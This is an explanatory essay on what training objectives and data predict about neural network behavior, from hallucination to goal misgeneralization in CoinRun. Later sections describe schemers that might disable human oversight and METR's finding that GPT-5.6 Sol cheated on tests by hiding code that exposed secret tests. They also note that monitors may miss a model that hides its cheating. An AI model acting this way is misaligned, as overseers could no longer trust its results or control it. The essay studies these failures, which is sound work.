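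The argument shows what an embedding must contain at a minimum. The embedding may contain more, which would fit with the surplus details in Mikulik's networks. A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the quantity in the form the probe recovers.

### Urns that a network could memorize

Both studies compared trained networks with the optimum for their training distribution. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where predictions based on that optimum are wrong for much of training. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from examples in the input without changing the weights.

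One of their three tasks involved urns of colored balls. A program made a fixed set of urns, and each training sequence consisted of balls drawn from one of them. Suppose there are only two urns of red and blue balls, one 80 percent red and the other 20 percent red. A *memorizing* predictor works out which of the two urns the balls probably came from. A *generalizing* predictor treats any mixture as possible and bases its prediction on the colors drawn so far. After ten red balls from a new urn that contains only red, the memorizing predictor gives an 80 percent probability that the next ball is red, because neither of its two urns has a higher share of red balls. The generalizing predictor gives a probability of 11/12, or 92 percent.

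On the training urns, memorizing nearly always has the lower loss, so someone predicting from the objective and the data alone would expect networks to memorize. With few urns they did, but with an intermediate number they first behaved like the generalizing predictor and switched to memorizing only after more training. With many urns, they were still generalizing when training ended.

To explain this, Wurgaft and colleagues added two assumptions about how networks learn: that they favor simple solutions, and that each additional training step counts for less than the one before. They treated the network's output as a blend of the two predictors, in which memorizing has the weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ and

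$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the loss is with memorizing, and $\Delta K$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, then raised the estimate to a power $\beta$. They chose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by fitting the formula to the behavior of trained networks.

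With invented values of $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\Delta L = 0.1$ and $\Delta K = 20$, memorizing has almost no weight after 10,000 steps, half the weight after 40,000 and nearly all of it after 90,000. If more urns doubled the penalty $\Delta K$ to 40, the number of steps needed to reach half the weight would quadruple to 160,000.

The formula described the networks well, including under conditions the researchers had not used to fit it. When the task was to fit a line to noisy points, the formula accounted for an average of 97 percent of the variation in the networks' predictions. Average agreement was 0.92 on a classification task, and the rank correlation was 0.97 on the urn task. The researchers also used the formula to predict that the switch to memorizing would be abrupt and that the time before the switch would grow faster than the number of urns. Both predictions held, except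 that the last two switches they observed came later than predicted.

This resource-rational analysis shares a weakness with others of its kind, because Wurgaft and colleagues took the two candidate strategies from earlier experiments and fitted three numbers to the networks' behavior. Wider networks memorized more, which the formula accommodates with a smaller $\beta$, but no one could have predicted from the task how much smaller it would be. They also call their measure of complexity a crucial limitation, since a program that compresses well may not be easy for a transformer to implement. However, three numbers covered snapshots from 11 training runs, which leaves much less freedom than choosing a new prior for every experiment. The prediction of when the switch would happen was also risky, because simply counting urns would not have given the same curve.

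Very early in training, neither predictor described the networks well. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examined a related task, where each symbol depends on the one before it. The best solutions use pairs of neighboring symbols, but simpler ones use only the frequency of each symbol. The network passed through distinct strategies during training, and its loss leveled off near the values that some of them would give. Knowing the optimum does little to help predict the behavior of a network that is still on one of those plateaus.

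### Networks in place of ideal observers

For most interesting tasks, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, nobody can derive the ideal observer. Ma and Peters suggest instead using a trained network as an upper bound on the performance achievable with a given task and architecture. Mikulik and colleagues propose using meta-learning to approximate optimal behavior when it is too hard to derive mathematically.

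In the coin experiment, researchers knew the optimum and used it to predict the network's behavior. Here they use the network's behavior to estimate the optimum, which assumes that the architecture can represent the best solution and that training has found it. A trained network's score is only a lower bound on the best possible score. If the network recognizes 90 percent of faces and a person recognizes 85 percent, the person may look nearly ideal, but a better network might reach 99 percent.

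The training examples also have to match the task that people face. An ideal observer adjusts when an image becomes noisier, as Ernst and Banks's human observers did. Ma and Peters report that networks trained on images with one level of noise fail at other levels. They also warn that a network trained on a toy version of a task may learn a strategy that would never work on the real one.

When researchers don't know the optimum for a task, they can still look for signs that a network used as a stand-in for it falls short. They can train a larger network, or train the same one for longer, and see whether the score rises. They can also try the method on a simplified version of the task where someone has derived the answer. If people outperform the network on the same images, the network is not an ideal observer.

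## How well does the training objective predict what language models do?

Nobody can calculate the best possible guess at the next word of an arbitrary web page, so researchers can't compare a language model with a known optimum, as they did with the coin-tossing networks. But they can work out which questions should be harder for a model trained on this task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. (Autoregression means next-word prediction.) They called their method the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes it as a computational-level analysis, which starts with the problem a system solves, before considering its mechanism.

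McCoy's group used 11 tasks. Most of them, such as sorting words, reversing a list or multiplying two numbers, have a simple procedure that always gives the right answer.

### Chanted or changed?

The rot-13 cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. The same steps decode a likely sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and an unlikely string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the likely sentences correctly and 13 percent of the unlikely strings.

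McCoy and colleagues expected this gap because of Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximizes

$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output})$$

The first factor measures how well the output fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the output is in general. In rot-13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq". For a reader who knows the cipher perfectly, "punagrq" can't come from "changed", so the first factor is zero for "changed", no matter how common the word is.

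Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model decodes the cipher less reliably, so the first factor is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed". If "changed" is 20 times as probable in that sentence, it scores 2 and "chanted" scores 0.9, so the model picks the wrong word. If the first factors were 0.99 and 0.01, "chanted" would win by 0.99 to 0.2. GPT-4 mistakenly wrote "changed" when decoding a sentence about names that people had "chanted for security reasons". On messages like this, with one unexpected word, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

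The same reasoning led to three predictions. Models should do better when the correct answer is likely text, because they default to common text when the answer is uncertain. They should also do better at tasks that appear often in the training text, because training on a task improves the first factor. Likely input text should sometimes help too, but less, since a network that has learned a skill can usually apply it to new inputs.

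| GPT-4's task | What differed | More likely version | Less likely version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Answer | 83% | 2% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

Across five tasks and five models, the probability of the answer made a statistically significant difference in all but two combinations of task and model. One of these was Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where it scored zero throughout. As predicted, the probability of the input usually mattered little. The exception was a task that asked for a public figure's birthday, which a model can't work out from the name unless the date appeared in its training data.

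McCoy's group argued that some questions are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't answer them. So they saw no need to find the best possible prompts, as long as they used the same kind for both versions of a task. When they asked GPT-4 to work step by step, it decoded many more messages, but the gaps remained.

### What the objective leaves to the data

The training objective implies that a model with an imperfect grasp of a task will lean toward likely answers, but finding out which answers are likely requires looking at the training text. McCoy and colleagues therefore described the problem a model has to solve in terms of its training task, training data and architecture, a division they took from Anderson's rational analysis.

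There are 25 ways to encode a message by shifting the alphabet, all equally complicated. In a large collection of web text, shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages encoded with each of these shifts, and under 3 percent with each of the others. If forums had settled on 12 instead of 13, the training objective would have been the same, but we should expect GPT-4 to have been good at 12 and bad at 13.

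Several other results depend on the training data in the same way. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 could often multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but did poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. Most of the models were better at counting lists whose length was a multiple of ten, because people write "30" far more often than "29". Pig Latin has several variants that differ only in the syllable they add to words beginning with a vowel. In one collection of text, McCoy's group found 68 descriptions that used "-way" and 8 that used "-hay", and the models tended to translate more accurately into the more common variants.

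The architecture matters because these predictions are about errors. A model with unlimited data and computing power could learn every shift exactly, and the likelihood of the message would then make no difference. McCoy and colleagues assumed that real models fall short of this but did not calculate how far short. They could therefore predict which of two questions would be harder but not by how much.

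### A model trained to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users but reported its length in tokens, so the researchers could measure how difficult a task was for o1 by the number of tokens it used as well as by its accuracy.

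The probability of the answer still affected o1's accuracy, which on ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely. o1 did almost equally well on common and rare tasks, but its scores on both were so high that the tests may have been too easy to show a difference. When the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with "i", o1 was substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order, which is much rarer in web text.

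| What differed | Effect on o1's accuracy | Effect on tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Remained on all four tasks tested | More tokens for unlikely answers on all four |
| Frequency of the task | Small or absent on five original pairs, clear on harder versions of two | Far more tokens for the rare version in two pairs, little difference in three |

Forming acronyms shows why it is useful to count tokens as well as measure accuracy. The model scored 100 percent when joining the first letters of a list of words and 99.9 percent when joining the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

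Later studies of other models are suggestive, but they test something different. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on decryption problems and reports that all of them often got names wrong. This fits the theory, because names are harder to guess from context than ordinary words, but it doesn't compare likely messages with unlikely ones. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found an average accuracy of 96 percent on standard probability exercises and 59 percent on counterintuitive ones, and models generally did better when they reasoned explicitly. But the two kinds of problem differ in more than how often people write them down.

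It is therefore unclear how far the original effects persist in the reasoning models of 2026. If a model decodes every message correctly, researchers can't use accuracy to detect the effects and would have to compare how many tokens the model needs for each one.

### Why would a model invent a birthday?

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, makes such errors likely even if the text contains no mistakes.

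Their proof connects writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

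Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of the test that the model misjudges, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

If a woman's birthday never appears in the training text, a model might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model as judge rejects every date. It is right about the 364 false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so it misjudges 50 percent. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. By the formula, the model must therefore err at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, of the time. This is consistent with picking a date at random, which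 gives a wrong answer 364 times in 365.

A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text in which people state birthdays very badly. Training also tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if a model gives the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities to correct the total lowers the loss.

The data determine how often a model has to guess. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we removed a mention at random, there would be a 20 percent chance that the remaining text didn't give that birthday. New questions that resemble the training text should therefore ask for a birthday missing from it about 20 percent of the time. This reasoning underlies the paper's best-known result, that a model fresh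 from this stage should have a hallucination rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once.

The exact theorem subtracts correction terms that are large for small data sets. For a well-calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18 percent with 100 million mentions, but only about 8 percent with one million. The theorem also applies only to facts without a pattern. Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, because the training text repeats it many times.

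### When to say "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have a reason to limit this training, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being correct earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than the model would get for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

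A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected score of $p - L(1-p)$. Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
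| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for wrong answers at the 75 percent threshold, but its formula gives 3. The right penalty depends on how the model is used, since a wrong guess about an elevator's capacity is worse than one about an acronym. Kalai's group therefore proposes that benchmarks state the penalty in each question.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the work, tests a simple remedy on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. On 4,326 factual questions, all four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so adopting the remedy would lower a developer's rank on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

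Developers compare versions of a model by their benchmark scores and keep the ones that do well, much as a breeder chooses among dogs. This selection isn't part of the loss formula, but if the scores reward guessing, it favors models that guess, whatever the training objective was. We can't work out from the scoring alone how much of the hallucination in released models comes from this selection. But OpenAI did release GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, even though it was slightly less accurate on a set of factual questions than the earlier o4-mini. That model answered nearly all of the questions and got over three quarters of them wrong.

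### What "trained to predict the next word" implies

Both theories depend less on next-word prediction than people tend to assume. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce one word at a time, and their proof covers any model fitted to the distribution of text, however it generates its output. McCoy and colleagues likewise expect any system that models text to be sensitive to how likely a string of words is. A network trained to fill gaps in the middle of sentences would probably also have trouble with "chanted". People also process likely sentences more easily, though McCoy's group suspects that likelihood affects them less, since they can apply an explicit procedure to any shift.

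A more serious objection is that next-word prediction is only the first training objective of a chat model. The original cipher study set later training aside because next-word prediction makes up most of the training, but a short stage can have a large effect. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as the first objective would lead one to expect, but it was much less so afterwards. Asked to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" across ten trials. The model receives the word as four tokens, including "EEP", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which had further training in reasoning, spelled the word out and correctly found one D.

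McCoy and colleagues accept this point in their study of o1 and say that a complete analysis has to include every kind of optimization. But the more objectives an analysis includes, the harder it is to prove wrong. They had expected that training in reasoning might weaken the old effects and that next-word prediction might preserve them. They found that the effects had partly weakened and partly persisted, and called this consistent with their approach, but almost any mixture would have been consistent with it. To make a risky prediction, they would have had to say beforehand how much each stage contributes, perhaps by testing a model before and after each one.

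Critics can also say that researchers knew about many of these failures, especially hallucination, before anyone derived them from the objective. This objection is weaker against the original cipher study. Someone who thinks of Pig Latin as a single skill has no reason to expect "-hay" to be harder than "-way", or to check whether a decoder does better on likely sentences. The researchers used the theory to decide what to test, and the results could have contradicted it.

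We learn little about how a model does the task from a successful prediction of this kind. A network could lower its loss on coded messages by learning one rule that shifts letters by any amount, or by learning a separate table for each common shift. GPT-4's near-total failure on the other 22 shifts suggests it learned something closer to separate tables. Claude 3 also did best on shifts of 13, but it decoded some of the rare shifts well, so McCoy's group thought it had a more general method. Both models had learned to predict the next word of mostly Internet text, and no one could have predicted from that alone which would do better on the rare shifts.

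## What was a network selected for when several rules earn the same score?

A rule that works for any shift and a table that covers only the shift of 13 earn the same score on rot-13 messages, so we can't tell from the score which one a network has learned. Biologists have the same difficulty with traits that always occur together. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober explained it using his young son's toy.

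*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes a toy made of a closed cylinder with several stacked discs inside, where the lower the disc, the smaller its holes. The cylinder holds small red balls, medium blue ones and large yellow ones. After a good shake, all the red balls are at the bottom. The toy has selected both the small balls and the red balls, since they are the same balls, but only size affects whether a ball fits through a hole. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* both traits but selection *for* smallness alone. Adding a large red ball and a small yellow one would confirm this, because the red one would stay at the top and the yellow one would fall to the bottom.

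In biology, there is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait if organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason (Sober 2008, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*).

### What does a frog snap at?

A leopard frog throws out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past at the right distance and speed. It can't tell a fly from a pellet. Where frogs evolved, enough of these things were flies for the habit to benefit the frogs. (Real frogs eat other prey too, but philosophers usually leave this out.) So the frog's ancestors might have been selected for catching flies, or for catching small dark moving things.

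Many philosophers have tried to settle this with Sober's method. If the dark specks had been pellets, frogs would not have evolved the habit. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles. The snap was therefore selected for catching flies. But by the same reasoning, if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to catch something else, so perhaps the snap was selected for catching food. Goode and Griffiths pointed out in 1995 that this reasoning eventually leads to the conclusion that the frog detects things that increase fitness. Artiga adds that it would give the same answer for every detector in every animal. That answer is no help in predicting where the frog's tongue will go.

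Goode and Griffiths accept several answers. An ecologist can say that the frog detects flies, and a neuroanatomist can say that it detects moving dark spots. Artiga objects that what the frog detects would then depend on who is asking. He also argues that the philosophers who settled on flies had misapplied Sober's distinction. When we test the toy, we change a ball and leave the holes alone, whereas in the argument about red triangles we change the flies and let evolution produce a different frog. We may learn from this how frogs would have evolved in another environment, but the actual frog will still snap at a pellet.

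### Granny's zinnias

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor drew a more radical conclusion from the frog, that natural selection can't distinguish catching flies from catching dark specks. He reasoned that if all the flies are dark specks and all the dark specks are flies, frogs that catch flies and frogs that catch dark specks catch the same things and leave equally many descendants.

A breeder can select for one of two traits that occur together, because she has that trait in mind. Fodor's example was a grandmother who selects her zinnias for their market price, even if the plants that sell best also have the most elaborate roots. Natural selection has no mind, so Fodor thought it could select for one trait rather than the other only if there were general laws about which traits win. He thought there were none, because whether being big or small is an advantage depends on the circumstances. Harnad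 reports that Fodor made much the same complaint about learning. If Fodor was right, there may be no fact about what a network was trained for either.

Fodor developed the argument with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They accepted that someone who gets tipsy on scotch with ice can find out which one caused it by trying each alone. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that "selection for" is also a claim about causes, so they can't reject it while accepting the claim about scotch. Geneticists can run the same kind of test on two genes that always occur together by disabling one, then the other, then both, and seeing which change affects survival and reproduction.

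Fodor conceded that the toy's mechanism makes it select for one trait and not the other. Sober asked why mechanisms in nature shouldn't also determine which trait is selected for.

There are also general models of the kind Fodor thought impossible, such as Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose a population of 200 males and 100 females has 300 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so males average 1.5 offspring and females average 3. A parent who produces only daughters can then expect twice as many grandchildren as one who produces the same number of sons. If mating is random and sons take as many resources to raise as daughters, selection will favor producing daughters in any species whenever males outnumber females.

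Fodor later said that the book did not reject all facts about selection for traits, only the possibility of a theory of them. Fisher's model is a good reason to doubt this narrower claim too. The mechanism of selection is usually easier to examine in a trained network than in a pond, since engineers can read the code that computes the reward.

### Is there always a right answer?

Rosenberg (2013) kept Darwin's theory and took Fodor's argument as a reason to accept that the content of mental states is indeterminate. Dennett had reached a similar view by 1990. He once umpired at first base in a baseball game, and on a close play he jerked up his thumb for "out" while shouting "safe". When the players asked which he had meant, he couldn't say. He decided in favor of the shout because he had more practice at speaking than at signaling, but anyone else could have reached the same verdict. He doubted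 that looking inside his brain would necessarily have settled it, since whatever a scientist found there would need interpreting too.

Dennett relied on Sober's distinction and believed that natural selection selects for traits. But he denied that "What is it for?" must have a single correct answer, or that some deeper fact must decide between two interpretations that work equally well.

Millikan replied that missing evidence about a history does not make the history itself indeterminate. She accepted that some purposes are unclear, such as that of a peacock's tail, which is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. But she thought that unclarity about one organ's purpose doesn't spread to the purposes of other organs. In the frog's case, she ruled out "small dark speck", because being a dark speck plays no direct part in how a successful snap helps the frog leave descendants. Whether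 the right description is "fly", "food" or some particular protein is vague, and she doubted that any principle could make it precise.

Millikan's view seems better suited to training than to evolution, because engineers can keep a complete record of a training run. The view makes little difference to predictions, though. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if its snap is for catching flies, and perhaps hasn't if there is no fact about what the snap is for, but it swallows the pellet either way.

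### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar case in the video game CoinRun. The agent, a network that chooses moves based on the picture on the screen, starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place.

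| Rule | Training: coin at the right end | Testing: coin somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Gets the coin, 10 points | Gets the coin, 10 points |
| Go right | Gets the coin, 10 points | Runs to the end, and scores only if the coin is in its way |

The two rules earn the same score in training because they lead the agent to the same place. In testing, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still competently avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from cases where an agent fails to do anything sensible in new surroundings.

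By Sober's method, training clearly rewarded touching the coin, because the code checked for contact and going right without it would have earned nothing. But anyone who used this answer to predict the agent's behavior in the new levels would have been wrong, because the agent had a habit of going right. Like the frog's habit, it served its purpose only under certain conditions, in this case while the coin was at the right end of the level.

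The agent sometimes got the coin, so the researchers estimated how often this would happen by accident by measuring how often an agent ran into an invisible coin. A follow-up, also called *CoinRun* (2023), made a similar comparison. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and the baseline in 55.50 percent. The small difference may mean only that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

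Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. Randomizing 2 percent of levels was enough to make agents much more likely to go for the coin, even though this created only a tiny difference in score to select on. If an agent that only goes right gets 55 percent of the randomly placed coins, it averages 9.91 points across all levels, against 10 for an agent that always reaches the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent still learned to find coins in the rest of it.

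A little variety in training is not always enough. In another of Langosco's experiments, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the mouse learned to go to that corner. The researchers then trained mice with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner. These mice still headed for the corner unless the region was quite large, probably because that remained a good way to start the search.

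### Two rules in one agent

The agent might have learned to go to the wall at the end rather than to go right, since both rules fitted the training levels. To find out which it had learned, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through it every time.

The method that trained this agent also trains a critic, an output that estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall and fell once the agent had passed through. The part that chose the moves had therefore learned to go right, while the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward. The same rewards in the same levels had produced two different rules, and neither depended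 on the coin.

### What breaks a tie?

If two rules earn the same score, something else must determine which one a network learns. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the network tends to learn the easier rule, either because that rule uses simpler features or because it gives the agent more frequent feedback.

Simplicity probably explains CoinRun, because an agent can go right without recognizing a coin. Frequency may explain an agent's behavior in another game, where it earned points only for opening chests and needed a key for each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good habit. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was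 carrying.

A small calculation shows how ease of learning can decide the matter. Suppose that a network should output 1 at the end of a level, where a wall and a coin are always present. The wall is large and gives a signal of 1, and the coin is small and gives a signal of 0.2. With weights $a$ and $b$, the loss is

$$L = (a + 0.2\,b - 1)^2$$

Each step of gradient descent changes $a$ five times as much as $b$, because the wall's signal is five times as strong. If both weights start at zero, training ends with $a$ at about 0.96 and $b$ at about 0.19. The wall then contributes 0.96 to the output and the coin 0.04, so the network outputs 0.04 when given a coin without a wall. A network that used only the coin would have had the same training loss.

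The starting weights, or initialization, also matter. If $a$ had started at 0 and $b$ at 5, the output would have been 1 from the beginning, and with no loss to reduce, training would have changed nothing. The network would have relied entirely on the coin. In Langosco's experiments, the random starting weights seem to have mattered less, since agents with different starting weights behaved the same way.

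Whether a rule is simple depends on the kind of network learning it. Langosco's group trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Color was evidently easier for this network to learn than shape, but that is hard to know before running the experiment.

Researchers have made some progress since then. The 2025 study of networks that learned about urns used a penalty for complexity to predict when a network would switch strategies. But this required first fitting three numbers to the behavior of trained networks, and those networks were small. For language models, *From personas to intentions* says that most existing methods describe how a model usually behaves and don't produce evidence that could distinguish between competing motives. It adds that some motives may be impossible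 to describe in ordinary language. As of 2026, engineers can name the biases that break ties, but there appears to be no general way to predict which rule those biases will favor in a large model.

### Does a trained agent seek reward?

The rule "get the reward" would also have scored well in CoinRun. It ties with "reach the coin" even in the test levels, because the coin always brings the reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes a choice that would distinguish the two rules. It calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent will take the reward instead of eating the pizza.

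Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning will not normally produce agents whose goal is reward. In his view, reward is what changes the network during training. When an action earns a reward, the algorithm strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and that computation may involve coins, walls or directions but not reward. The CoinRun agent fits this description, because it saw only the screen and ran past the coins that would have earned it points.

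In 2023 Turner added that the essay was about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's choices directly and don't require it to predict the consequences of its actions. Langosco's agents learned by one of these methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This is plausible for an agent that predicts how much reward each plan will bring and carries out the plan with the most, and Turner's note doesn't rule out such agents. Language models are harder to classify, because a model trained by a policy gradient can also read about rewards and reason about how its developers will score an answer.

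Saying that a network was selected for getting reward does not settle which rule it was selected for, because this is true of every network that reinforcement learning produces, much as every adaptation of the frog increased its fitness. A network that seeks reward behaves differently from one that doesn't, but both got reward in training.

### Motives that would have survived training

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a way to work out which motives would have survived the selection process. A follow-up by one of them, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes the idea in terms of cognitive patterns, the parts of a network's processing that drive its behavior. Some patterns lead to actions in training that cause training to keep those patterns, which makes them more likely to influence the network after its release.

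The follow-up describes three kinds of pattern that would do well. Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after release, for its own sake. Schemers have some other long-term goal and try to score well because release would give them the power to pursue it. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to be rewarded in training, such as flattering the user or writing a program that contains the answers a test expects.

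In training, a schemer, a reward-seeker and a kludge would all do whatever scored best, including cheating if cheating worked. After release, a schemer might try to disable human oversight. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available. A kludge would be unlikely to carry out a plan very different from anything in its training.

The model rules out motives that would have lowered the score, but it doesn't favor any of these three, because they earn the same score. The follow-up also says that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection affects its motives, which might be the most important cause. Testing is also harder than in CoinRun, where an agent that runs right will do so whether or not the coin has been moved. A schemer that recognized a test could behave as it did in training, as some evolved programs did without any motive.

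### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

In June 2026 the research organization METR tried to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

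METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

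| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The first figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer. The second is so uncertain because leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three a reliable measurement. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

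"Solve the task" and "pass the tests" earn the same score whenever honest work is the only way to pass. When the model found a shortcut, the two rules favored different actions, and it often took the shortcut. This resembles the case of the moved coin, but it doesn't identify a motive. A model that seeks high scores would cheat this way, and so would one with a narrow habit, learned in training, of exploiting tests. Turner regards most such cheating as finding an unintended solution rather than seeking reward for its own sake. METR cautions that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

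OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehavior was so easy to see, because OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR could become more worried about a future model that misbehaved much less, since monitors may be unable to tell a model that has stopped cheating from one that has learned to hide it.

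## Does the training data predict what the objective leaves open?

Moving the coin in a few of CoinRun's training levels changed what the agents learned, although the reward stayed the same. Similarly, in every environment natural selection favors leaving descendants, but it has produced white fur in the Arctic and sand-colored fur in deserts.

The strongest claim for the training data is that, given the objective and architecture, a careful enough reader of the data can predict whatever the objective leaves open. This would be false if a network behaved in a way that no careful reader of its data would have expected, or if the same data had different effects on networks that differed only in their starting weights. An explanation devised after seeing the behavior doesn't count as a prediction.

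### Six thousand insecure programs

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) reports an experiment first published in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 new examples. Each example paired a request for code with a program that had a security flaw, and the answer never mentioned the flaw.

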